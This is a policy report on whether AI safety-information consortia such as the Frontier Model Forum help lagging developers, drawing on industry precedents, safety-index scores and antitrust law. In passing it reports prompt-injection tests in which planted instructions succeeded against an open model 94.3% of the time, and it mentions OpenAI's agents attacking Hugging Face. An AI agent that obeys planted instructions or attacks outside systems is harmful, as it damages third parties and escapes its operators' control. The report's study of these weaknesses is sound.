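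Outsiders faced further barriers. At first, a manufacturer that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. After strong criticism, it suspended the ban on sales in late 1991 and later dropped the exclusive licences. Members could still buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also refused to admit the US operations of a Japanese company in 1988.

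Irwin and Klenow studied how SEMATECH membership affected research spending by comparing 71 US firms, six of them members, from 1970 to 1993. Non-members' average research spending rose from 7.4% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards, while members' rose only from 10.5% to 11.4%. After adjusting for each firm's age, its past spending and industry conditions each year, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research than they otherwise would have, about 9% of the sample's total research spending.

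They read this as good news. If fourteen firms would each have run the same experiment, sharing one saves thirteen without any loss of knowledge. Members' profits as a share of sales also rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members', as one would expect if they were saving money, though the effects on investment and productivity were too uncertain to measure. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

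Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), obtained part of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out at 0.01 when they reran it. Only 11 of the 71 firms were broad chip makers like SEMATECH's members, and a dozen did not make chips at all. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five years of data, but their estimates varied a lot depending on which firms they included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

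The meaning of a reduction in research spending is also disputed. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set research budgets jointly may spend less when little of their knowledge leaks to rivals, for reasons unrelated to avoiding duplication. Sharing can also increase research. In an invented example, two firms each need $30 million of groundwork before they can start a $20 million project that would earn $45 million. Neither starts, because the total of $50 million exceeds the earnings. If they split the groundwork, each pays $35 million in total and both go ahead. A consortium that paid for basic safety tests might similarly make further safety work worthwhile for a firm that could not afford to start from nothing.

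A study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, gives some evidence about who gained from SEMATECH. It looked at how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The announcements strongly raised the value of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for specialists such as Intel. Non-members seemed to benefit somewhat too. This fits Irwin and Klenow's earlier work on chip production, reported in *Sematech* (1996), which found that firms keep most production knowledge to themselves but that a significant fraction reaches others.

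Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers. The rest stayed, and after the government subsidy ended in 1996, members paid more than before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain evidence that a substantial number of them found SEMATECH worthwhile. By 1999 it had become an international organisation with foreign members. The US industry had recovered by then, though a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors probably explain much of the recovery.

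### Japanese research consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, but *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) covers about 145 Japanese consortia that the government helped to organise between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the types of patent closest to each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the members' patents of those types before, during and after the consortium, and compared the counts with those of similar firms that did not take part.

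Patenting rose among both members and non-members after a consortium began. Some of the increase among non-members may be spillover, and some may reflect the government's tendency to choose promising fields. Members' patenting rose more, but in the strictest comparison the extra increase was modest, about 5%.

Consortia produced more patents when their members worked on similar technologies, and so had more to learn from each other. They produced fewer when members sold competing products, although this effect was weaker and was not statistically significant in the strictest test. In one of the main estimates, a consortium whose members were one standard deviation more similar in technology than average produced about 14% more patents, and one whose members competed one standard deviation more than average produced about 8% fewer. Consortia doing basic research also did better than those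 doing applied research, and the size of the budget mattered surprisingly little.

Patent records also suggest that firms withheld discoveries from their consortia. Patents that came directly from a consortium's research usually belonged to the consortium, not to the firm that made the discovery. Members' lead over non-members in patenting shrank to its lowest level in the seventh and eighth years, when many consortia were ending or had just ended, and then grew sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms delayed filing useful patents until they could keep them. Their interviews also showed that firms often ran parallel research in-house when a consortium's technology looked commercially valuable. AI developers that discover a profitable safety method during joint work would also be tempted to withhold it.

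*Japanese Research Consortia*, an earlier study by the same pair, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), found that participating firms often spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because more knowledge passed between them. Irwin and Klenow found the opposite effect on spending. The results may differ because the Japanese government tried to bring together firms with complementary skills and often chose firms that did not compete directly.

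Neither SEMATECH nor the Japanese consortia are good evidence about weak firms. Branstetter and Sakakibara selected companies for which research and patent data were available, and describe both the participants and the comparison group as "technologically elite". Their results would apply better to cooperation between Google and Meta than between Google and a small start-up.

### Cybersecurity: small members of sharing centres

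AI developers' exchange of threat warnings looks most like the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers in cybersecurity, but unfortunately there is little research on them. The financial sector's centre dates from 1999, and many other sectors have one. In theory, small firms should gain the most. A local bank with one security employee will see few attacks of its own to learn from, but it can receive warnings that a large bank's analysts prepared.

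Whether it gains depends on whether that one employee has time to read the warnings. No published study appears to compare breaches at small members with breaches at similar firms outside. Such a study would be difficult because companies often conceal breaches. Members and non-members may also differ in how carefully they look for breaches, so a firm that joined could appear to have more only because it found them. King and Lenox could study chemical plants only because the law made every plant report.

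The indirect evidence is mixed. The 2002 poll that Gordon and colleagues cite found that few companies reported incidents to these centres, which would leave a small member with little to receive. Compulsory rules could fill the gap, but RAND, a US research organisation, warned that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms. RAND had examined seven American security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for AI. Its warning concerns regulation, so it reveals little about whether a small firm should join a voluntary centre.

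### How AI developers compare

Four conditions help explain why some of these schemes worked better than others: whether anyone could punish members, whether outsiders inspected them, how directly members competed, and whether they shared a reputation. The table entries are judgements, and the last row describes the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2026.

| Scheme | Sanctions | Outside inspection | Product rivalry between members | Shared reputation |
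|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Expulsion possible but unused | None required | Mixed | Strong |
| INPO | Higher premiums, regulator's power to shut a plant | Staff from other plants, and the regulator | Low in its early decades | Very strong |
| US aviation programmes | Strong regulator, with leniency for those who report | The regulator and accident investigators | High on fares, low on safety | Strong |
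| SEMATECH | Compulsory dues | Government reviews | Mixed | Weak |
| Japanese consortia | Few | Government organised them | Usually low | Weak |
| Frontier Model Forum | None published | None of the exchange; evaluators inside two members | High | Partial |

AI developers resemble the early chemical programme in their approach to sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum has published no penalty for members that contribute nothing or whose safety practice slips, and the White House Accord has none either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that standards should be mandatory because developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that wants regulation, but the Future of Life Institute found similar backsliding on companies' pledges to pause.

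The Forum asks prospective members for a safety record, while the CMA made Responsible Care a condition of belonging to a general trade association that most large chemical firms had other reasons to join. Adverse selection is therefore less of a danger for the Forum, but the risk that members relax after they join is about the same.

An exchange also has to be careful about punishment, because it depends on people admitting problems. Aviation treats a reported mistake more leniently than a hidden one, and AI developers could do the same. A rule might expel a member that concealed a known vulnerability or failed to fix it, while protecting one that reported a vulnerability promptly. Developers cannot by themselves reproduce the backing that INPO gets from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, because no US statute yet gives an agency similar licensing power over AI models.

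AI developers are changing most quickly in their use of outside inspection. In the Tuck article, King writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and King and Lenox argued that the enforcers should be informed outsiders. METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI comes close to this, and in one respect goes further than Responsible Care did in its first years. But METR works under an agreement with each company and does not report to the Forum, which cannot act on its findings. INPO's inspectors could compare every plant in the country on one scale, while METR has had inside access to two developers and its findings are subject to redaction.

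No public register of AI incidents is as complete as the Toxic Release Inventory, so if the Forum's members were improving more slowly than nonmembers, as the chemical firms were, nobody outside the Forum could currently tell.

AI developers differ from nuclear operators most clearly in how directly they compete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers and release new models every few weeks or months. The Japanese results suggest that this rivalry should reduce what they gain from cooperating. But in Japan, having similar technology helped more than rivalry hurt, and jailbreaks that work across companies show that AI developers' technology is very similar. Patents are an imperfect guide to safety findings, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight. It does suggest that developers should gain the most from joint work on basic questions, such as how to test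 a model for deception, and the least from work on features that customers pay for.

Shared reputation is the hardest condition to judge. Few people could tell one chemical company from another, but users of ChatGPT or Claude know whose product they are using, and newspapers name the company when something goes wrong. The public would probably judge AI developers as a group only after a disaster, as it did nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

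King and Lenox also warn that an industry can protect its shared reputation without changing its conduct. Fishermen who protect a shared stock of fish have to leave fish in the sea, but a chemical trade association can protect its members' good name by changing what the public thinks, even if their emissions stay the same. A safety-sharing consortium with no outside checks could likewise satisfy legislators and customers, and the member with the weakest safeguards would gain from joining without improving them much.

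## Whether the gaps between AI developers have narrowed

Most laggards have not moved closer to the leaders since the Frontier Model Forum began in 2023, though they should have if laggards gain most from a safety-sharing consortium. The three companies with the best safety grades are further ahead of the others than they were at the end of 2024. Outside those three, only Meta has gained on Anthropic, and Meta belongs to the Forum. A consortium that helps its members could produce this pattern, but so could several other causes. The Forum has reported improvements across its members without giving figures, so the evidence comes from outsiders who score companies mainly on what the companies publish.

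### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, against absolute standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

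The table gives overall scores from the editions of December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The maximum is 4.3.

| Company | In the Forum | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
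| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | No | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | No | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Gap between top and bottom | | 1.48 | 2.27 | 1.69 | 2.33 |
| Same gap, six original companies | | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |

The gap between the top and bottom companies is now the widest of the four editions. Part of the increase comes from adding low-scoring companies such as Mistral, which finished last in its first appearance. But the gap also grew among the six companies that appear in every edition.

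The December 2025 edition looks like an exception, because the overall gap shrank. Yet *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of that edition, described "a clear and growing divide" between the top three companies and the rest. Both descriptions are accurate, because DeepSeek's score nearly tripled, which raised the bottom of the range, while the distance between the third and fourth companies grew from 0.53 to 0.91. By July 2026 that distance had fallen to 0.69, mostly because Meta improved, and DeepSeek had lost most of its gain.

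If a company's score triples and then halves within a year, its safety practices probably haven't changed that much. When a company publishes little, a few documents or one unanswered questionnaire can change its grade a lot. xAI answered the Institute's survey for earlier editions but not this one, and its information-sharing grade fell from C to D. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain. The Institute also changed the indicators between editions and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which grade changes are larger than ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

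Even so, the four Forum members' average rose from 1.41 in December 2024 to 2.07 in July 2026, while the average for the two outsiders with a full record, xAI and Z.ai, fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

The changes within the Forum fit the view that laggards gain most. The July 2025 edition was the first after the members signed their information-sharing agreement. Over the following year Anthropic gained 0.02, OpenAI 0.18, Google DeepMind 0.25 and Meta 0.26, so the lower a member started, the more it gained. But Z.ai, which is not a member, also gained 0.26 that year. The reviewers thought its rating largely reflected Chinese regulation, which suggests that a company can improve as much as Meta did for reasons unrelated to sharing.

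The leaders' gains are also small partly because they had been weakening their own pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described such retreats as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. If the leaders keep weakening their promises, the gap could narrow without any laggard becoming safer.

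### Published safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve of the 20 had done so by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number was still twelve that December, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six signatories, including Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All six Forum members kept the promise, compared with six of the 14 other signatories.

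A count of frameworks gives detailed and vague ones the same weight, so Stelling and colleagues also scored their contents. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and others checked the scores for consistency. The scores cover only the text, so a company could score well without following its framework.

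Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit, and they average 29%. The nine later adopters average 16%, so later frameworks are generally less thorough. But Meta (21%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%) both scored above Google DeepMind (20%), although SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Meta also scored highest on risk modelling, which means spelling out how a catastrophe could happen, and xAI came second. The leaders can therefore learn from some later adopters.

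xAI's framework became weaker before it was final. A draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published that August, left them out.

The next table shows the average score of the six Forum members and the average score of the six other developers. The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best passage any developer had written on each criterion.

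| Part of the framework | Forum members | Other developers | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 20% | 13% | 47% |
| Setting limits on acceptable risk | 21% | 13% | 39% |
| Safeguards against the risks | 30% | 12% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 26% | 19% | 75% |
| Overall | 24% | 14% | 54% |

Members do better on every part, and their lead is largest on safeguards. Shared knowledge ought to help most with safeguards, but money and staff also help most there.

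The last column is evidence against the idea that laggards mainly lack access to what leaders know. All twelve frameworks are public, so any company could copy the best passages without joining anything. Cohere would gain 46 points by doing this and Anthropic 20, but no company has done it. The gap between the typical score and the best available is widest on governance, where many of the measures, such as appointing a senior officer responsible for risk, involve no secrets. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and the median score was zero. Reluctance to make binding commitments explains this better than ignorance does. However, a smaller company that copied a leader's promise to run elaborate tests would also need people able to run them.

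### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done.

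They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four questions, one of which asks whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched for answers in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero on it.

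The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, the next eight 44.6%, and Apple 13.3%. The scores divide more cleanly by Forum membership. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The two divisions are almost the same, because the first seven signatories were the six companies now in the Forum plus Inflection, a small developer that never joined. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average of the second group, so the early signatories' lead comes entirely from Forum companies. Inflection's score is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

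The confidential exchange cannot explain the members' lead, because the members agreed to it in March 2025, after the period Wang and colleagues studied. The Forum's earlier activities, such as its workshops and technical reports, might have helped a little. Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months and each scored 66.7%, lower than the four founders but higher than every outsider. They may have improved very quickly, but more likely they were already ahead when they joined. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the early signatories' practices probably matched the commitments better from the start.

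Some of the lead comes from the scoring. One of the 30 questions is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information on risks, and most companies that passed did so because of the Forum. That question accounts for at most 3.3 points of the nearly 34-point difference. The comparison also includes several outsiders that largely do not develop models, so promises about protecting model weights hardly apply to them.

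Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their study cannot show a trend, but an earlier comparison exists for Meta. In 2023, before Meta joined the Forum, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compared companies' safety policies with UK government recommendations and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues gave Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%, and a year later Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Each group asked different questions, so the scores do not form a consistent series, but all three assessed what the companies had put in writing, and Meta's position relative to Google improved each time.

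That is the best evidence of a laggard catching up inside the Forum, but it is ambiguous. Meta joined in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul promise to publish a framework, so either could have prompted the improvement. The Future of Life Institute's grades, which cover much more than written policy, show a smaller change, with Meta trailing Google DeepMind by 0.90 in December 2024 and by 0.69 in July 2026.

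### Safety practice compared with capability

The capability gaps between developers are small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra only three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. A Townhall columnist estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, though Moonshot's did better than Google's on one knowledge-work test. These figures show the gap at one moment, and its size depends on the test. For example, when the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on Arena, a public leaderboard.

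The safety grades allow a rough comparison, also in months. Meta scored 1.32 in July 2026, exactly what OpenAI scored in December 2024, which puts Meta 19 months behind OpenAI. Every company outside the Forum scored below 1.0 in July 2026, less than half of Anthropic's 2.13 in the first edition, so they are more than 19 months behind Anthropic. The scale has shifted a little between editions, so the exact number of months means little, but the safety gap is much larger than the four-month gap in capabilities. Laggards have evidently been much better at catching up on capabilities than on safety practices.

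Mistral, which develops open models, told AFP that the Future of Life Institute's framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly valid. For example, one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights, and Mistral scored badly on those too.

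Tests of the models show a similar pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. Planted instructions eventually succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the best Google model. Gray Swan launched its tracker only in December 2026, so it cannot yet show whether this gap is growing.

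### Other explanations for the members' lead

The simplest alternative explanation is the Forum's entry rules. They can explain why members were ahead at the start, but they can account for the growth in that lead only if the companies admitted were also the ones most likely to keep improving. That is quite possible, because a company that has hired a large safety team tends to keep producing safety work.

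New laws are another strong candidate explanation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sign a code of practice must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws in force or on the way. It found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. Four of them are Forum members, and the fifth, xAI, is not. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, a month before the Californian law took effect. Because the law now requires frameworks from members and non-members alike, they are poor evidence of the Forum's influence.

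Public incidents lower a company's grade directly, and they may push the company to improve later. The Institute added an indicator for serious incidents in July 2026, and reviewers failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. Evidence collection for that edition ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their companies. If OpenAI scores higher in the next edition, the Hugging Face attack will be at least as good an explanation as safety knowledge shared by its rivals.

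There is less evidence about customers. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan argues that businesses running open-weight models on their own machines want to know that the models behave reasonably by default. Customers can also want fewer restraints. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, as they sought defence contracts.

The rankings may also change behaviour. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company publicly ranked sixth out of eight, as Meta was in December 2025, has a reason to improve that does not depend on membership.

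The next edition will be harder to interpret than the last. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Companies may start preparing for such a law before it exists. Signatories of the White House Accord must also hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which should raise the grades of Forum members and xAI at the same time.

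### A comparison that would separate the causes

Company grades cannot answer the question, because too few companies have them and too many things changed at once. A better measure would be something the exchange should affect directly, such as how many days a developer takes to fix a flaw after someone discovers it. Researchers would need that figure for members and outsiders, before and after March 2025, and for both flaws the exchange covers, such as jailbreaks, and flaws it doesn't, such as biased answers.

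The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average days to fix a flaw | Before the exchange | After | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, flaws the exchange covers | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Outsiders, same kinds of flaw | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Members, flaws the exchange does not cover | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Outsiders, same kinds of flaw | 45 | 42 | 3 |

On flaws that the exchange covers, members saved 13 days more than outsiders. Comparing members with outsiders removes the effect of whatever affected everybody, such as better tools or a new law. Members also saved 2 days more than outsiders on flaws that the exchange does not cover, probably because they were hiring more safety staff anyway. Subtracting those 2 days leaves 11 that the exchange could plausibly have saved.

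The averages would still not show which members gained. A fall from 30 days to 12 could come from a leader that went from 10 to 7 and a laggard that went from 50 to 17, or from two companies that improved equally. The researchers would have to repeat the calculation for each member, and also record who sent each warning to see whether the laggard was contributing any.

Some of the data already exist. The Forum presumably knows which warnings passed through its system and when, and its new scale for rating jailbreaks would let researchers compare flaws of equal severity. The period before March 2025 is harder to reconstruct. Researchers could run old attacks against old models, but only those still available. Companies can withdraw closed models, while anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still test it. The history of outsiders such as DeepSeek is therefore easier to recover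 than that of the Forum's own members.

With six members, one unusual company could distort any result. Counting flaws instead of companies gives many more observations, but the same team makes all of a company's fixes, so they are not really independent. Another difficulty is that members probably tell each other about the most serious flaws, which they would have fixed fastest anyway.

The Forum's planned pilot with outside developers is the best opportunity for a cleaner test. If several companies qualified and the Forum admitted them a few months apart, in random order, researchers could compare those already receiving warnings with those still waiting. All of them would face the same laws and have met the same admission standard. But some companies would wait longer for warnings about real flaws, so the Forum would need to send warnings about the most dangerous flaws to everybody at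 once.

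## How antitrust law and membership rules shift the gains

A safety-sharing consortium is an agreement between competitors, so antitrust law affects what its members feel able to share. The consortium's rules help determine which firms can use it. Both affect large and small companies differently. Tern, a developer invented to illustrate this, earns $100 million a year, employs 15 safety staff and sells access to a closed model that trails the leaders' models. Like the laggard in the earlier examples, it has 4 safety findings. The leader has 10, including 3 of Tern's 4.

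### What US and EU law forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

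Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that they might treat a joint pause in AI development the same way, because competitors would be agreeing when to stop developing and releasing products. Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs.

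The table applies these rules to the main forms of cooperation. The risk ratings are judgements, since no court has ruled on any of these forms.

| Cooperation | Likely legal test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about jailbreaks and attackers | Rule of reason | Low |
| Testing a rival's released model | Rule of reason | Low |
| Testing a rival's unreleased model | Rule of reason | Higher, because the tester may learn release plans |
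| Voluntary common standards | Rule of reason | Depends on whether they exclude rivals |
| Agreeing to delay releases or pause development | Possibly illegal per se | High |

The antitrust risk of a pause also depends on how companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. The risk is greatest if they sign a contract with each other, and smaller if each signs separately with the same auditor. Felstead points out that commitments, checks and penalties make a pause effective but also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

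Losing an antitrust case hurts small firms most. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each participant can be liable for the whole sum. If a court found $100 million of harm, any one participant could have to pay $300 million. That is three years of revenue for Tern but 0.6% of a year's revenue for a leader that takes in $50 billion.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers this risk for joint research. It guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. In the example, the award would fall to $100 million. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, and its notification process suits formal projects better than an engineer's urgent call to a rival.

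Companies also have less official advice than they used to. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In early 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one by July, according to AI Central. A company can ask either agency to review a specific plan, but a reply often takes months.

EU law starts from a similar ban and exempts some joint research automatically. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the current regulation, from 2023, which is based on the view that joint research makes the most progress when partners contribute complementary skills. The exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and all partners must have access to the final results. Tern and another small developer would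 easily qualify. A group that included OpenAI and Google probably would not, and would have to justify its agreement individually.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety discussions. Felstead argues for legal protection mainly because company lawyers fear lawsuits. Even if most safety cooperation would hold up in court, the prospect of years of litigation can stop it. Felstead suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones.

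There is some direct evidence of this effect. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole told Congress that Forum members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. The article adds that legal review may deter startups even more, as they have fewer resources for it. Its writers have a stake, having drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill, but they concede that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

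Opponents doubt that the companies need a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

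OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with concerns. On 17 September he said none had asked to meet.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Lehane was describing work that had already begun without a waiver, and the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement without one too. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The case for an exemption is weakest for sharing warnings, which is probably legal already. It is stronger for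 a joint slowdown, but a leader could most easily use that kind of exemption to protect its position.

Official guidance is the obvious compromise. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The US government issued reassuring guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, but it did not bind private plaintiffs or states, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Guidance would therefore help large developers, which mainly need to know how regulators will act, more than it would help Tern, which a single private lawsuit could ruin.

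### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

The text, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law:

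- exchanging information or assistance about a covered security risk, where assistance can include software, hardware, data and staff
- agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce a covered risk, after written notice to the Justice Department

The covered risks are theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and loss of human control. AI self-improvement is also covered if it could lead to any of these, as is unauthorised access that could do so or that serves one of the four countries. Participants must act in good faith and almost exclusively for a security purpose, and they bear the burden of proving it. A recipient must also have reasonable internal controls against other uses of what it learns.

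The exemption would protect a closed group. It applies to any "2 or more non-Federal entities" and does not require them to admit anyone else or publish anything, so the Forum's six members could use it while leaving Tern out. Tern could also use it to exchange warnings with other small developers. But a group of laggards would have few findings to pool, so they would gain less from the exemption than the Forum's members would.

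The bill offers outsiders some protection, mainly against misuse of information exchanges. Its provisions on exchanging information and assistance do not permit price-fixing, monopolisation or boycotts. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), presents these limits as general, but the bill does not apply them to agreements on delay. A boycott disguised as a safety delay would still fail the bill's purpose test. But if companies met that test, the government could stop them only by showing that their delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall, not merely that it harmed a smaller competitor.

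Suppose several leaders agreed to release new models only to trusted partners for the first three months, an approach Just Security discusses as a defence against distillation. If Tern's engineers used those models to write code, they would get them three months later than the leaders' own engineers. Tern could not look up the reason, because the bill keeps the companies' notice to the Justice Department secret.

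Congress appears not to have acted on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee in July, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. On 4 December, Eastland named three AI chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the final version, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The exemption was not among them, but it may still have been included, since the article is about chips and the full text was not yet public.

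### Reciprocity and limits on use

A consortium can require members to contribute in return for what they receive. Trading findings one for one favours leaders, because Tern would get only 1 of the 7 it lacks. If members instead promise to report every serious flaw they find, Tern gets all 7 in return for its 1. That rule favours small firms, provided they report honestly.

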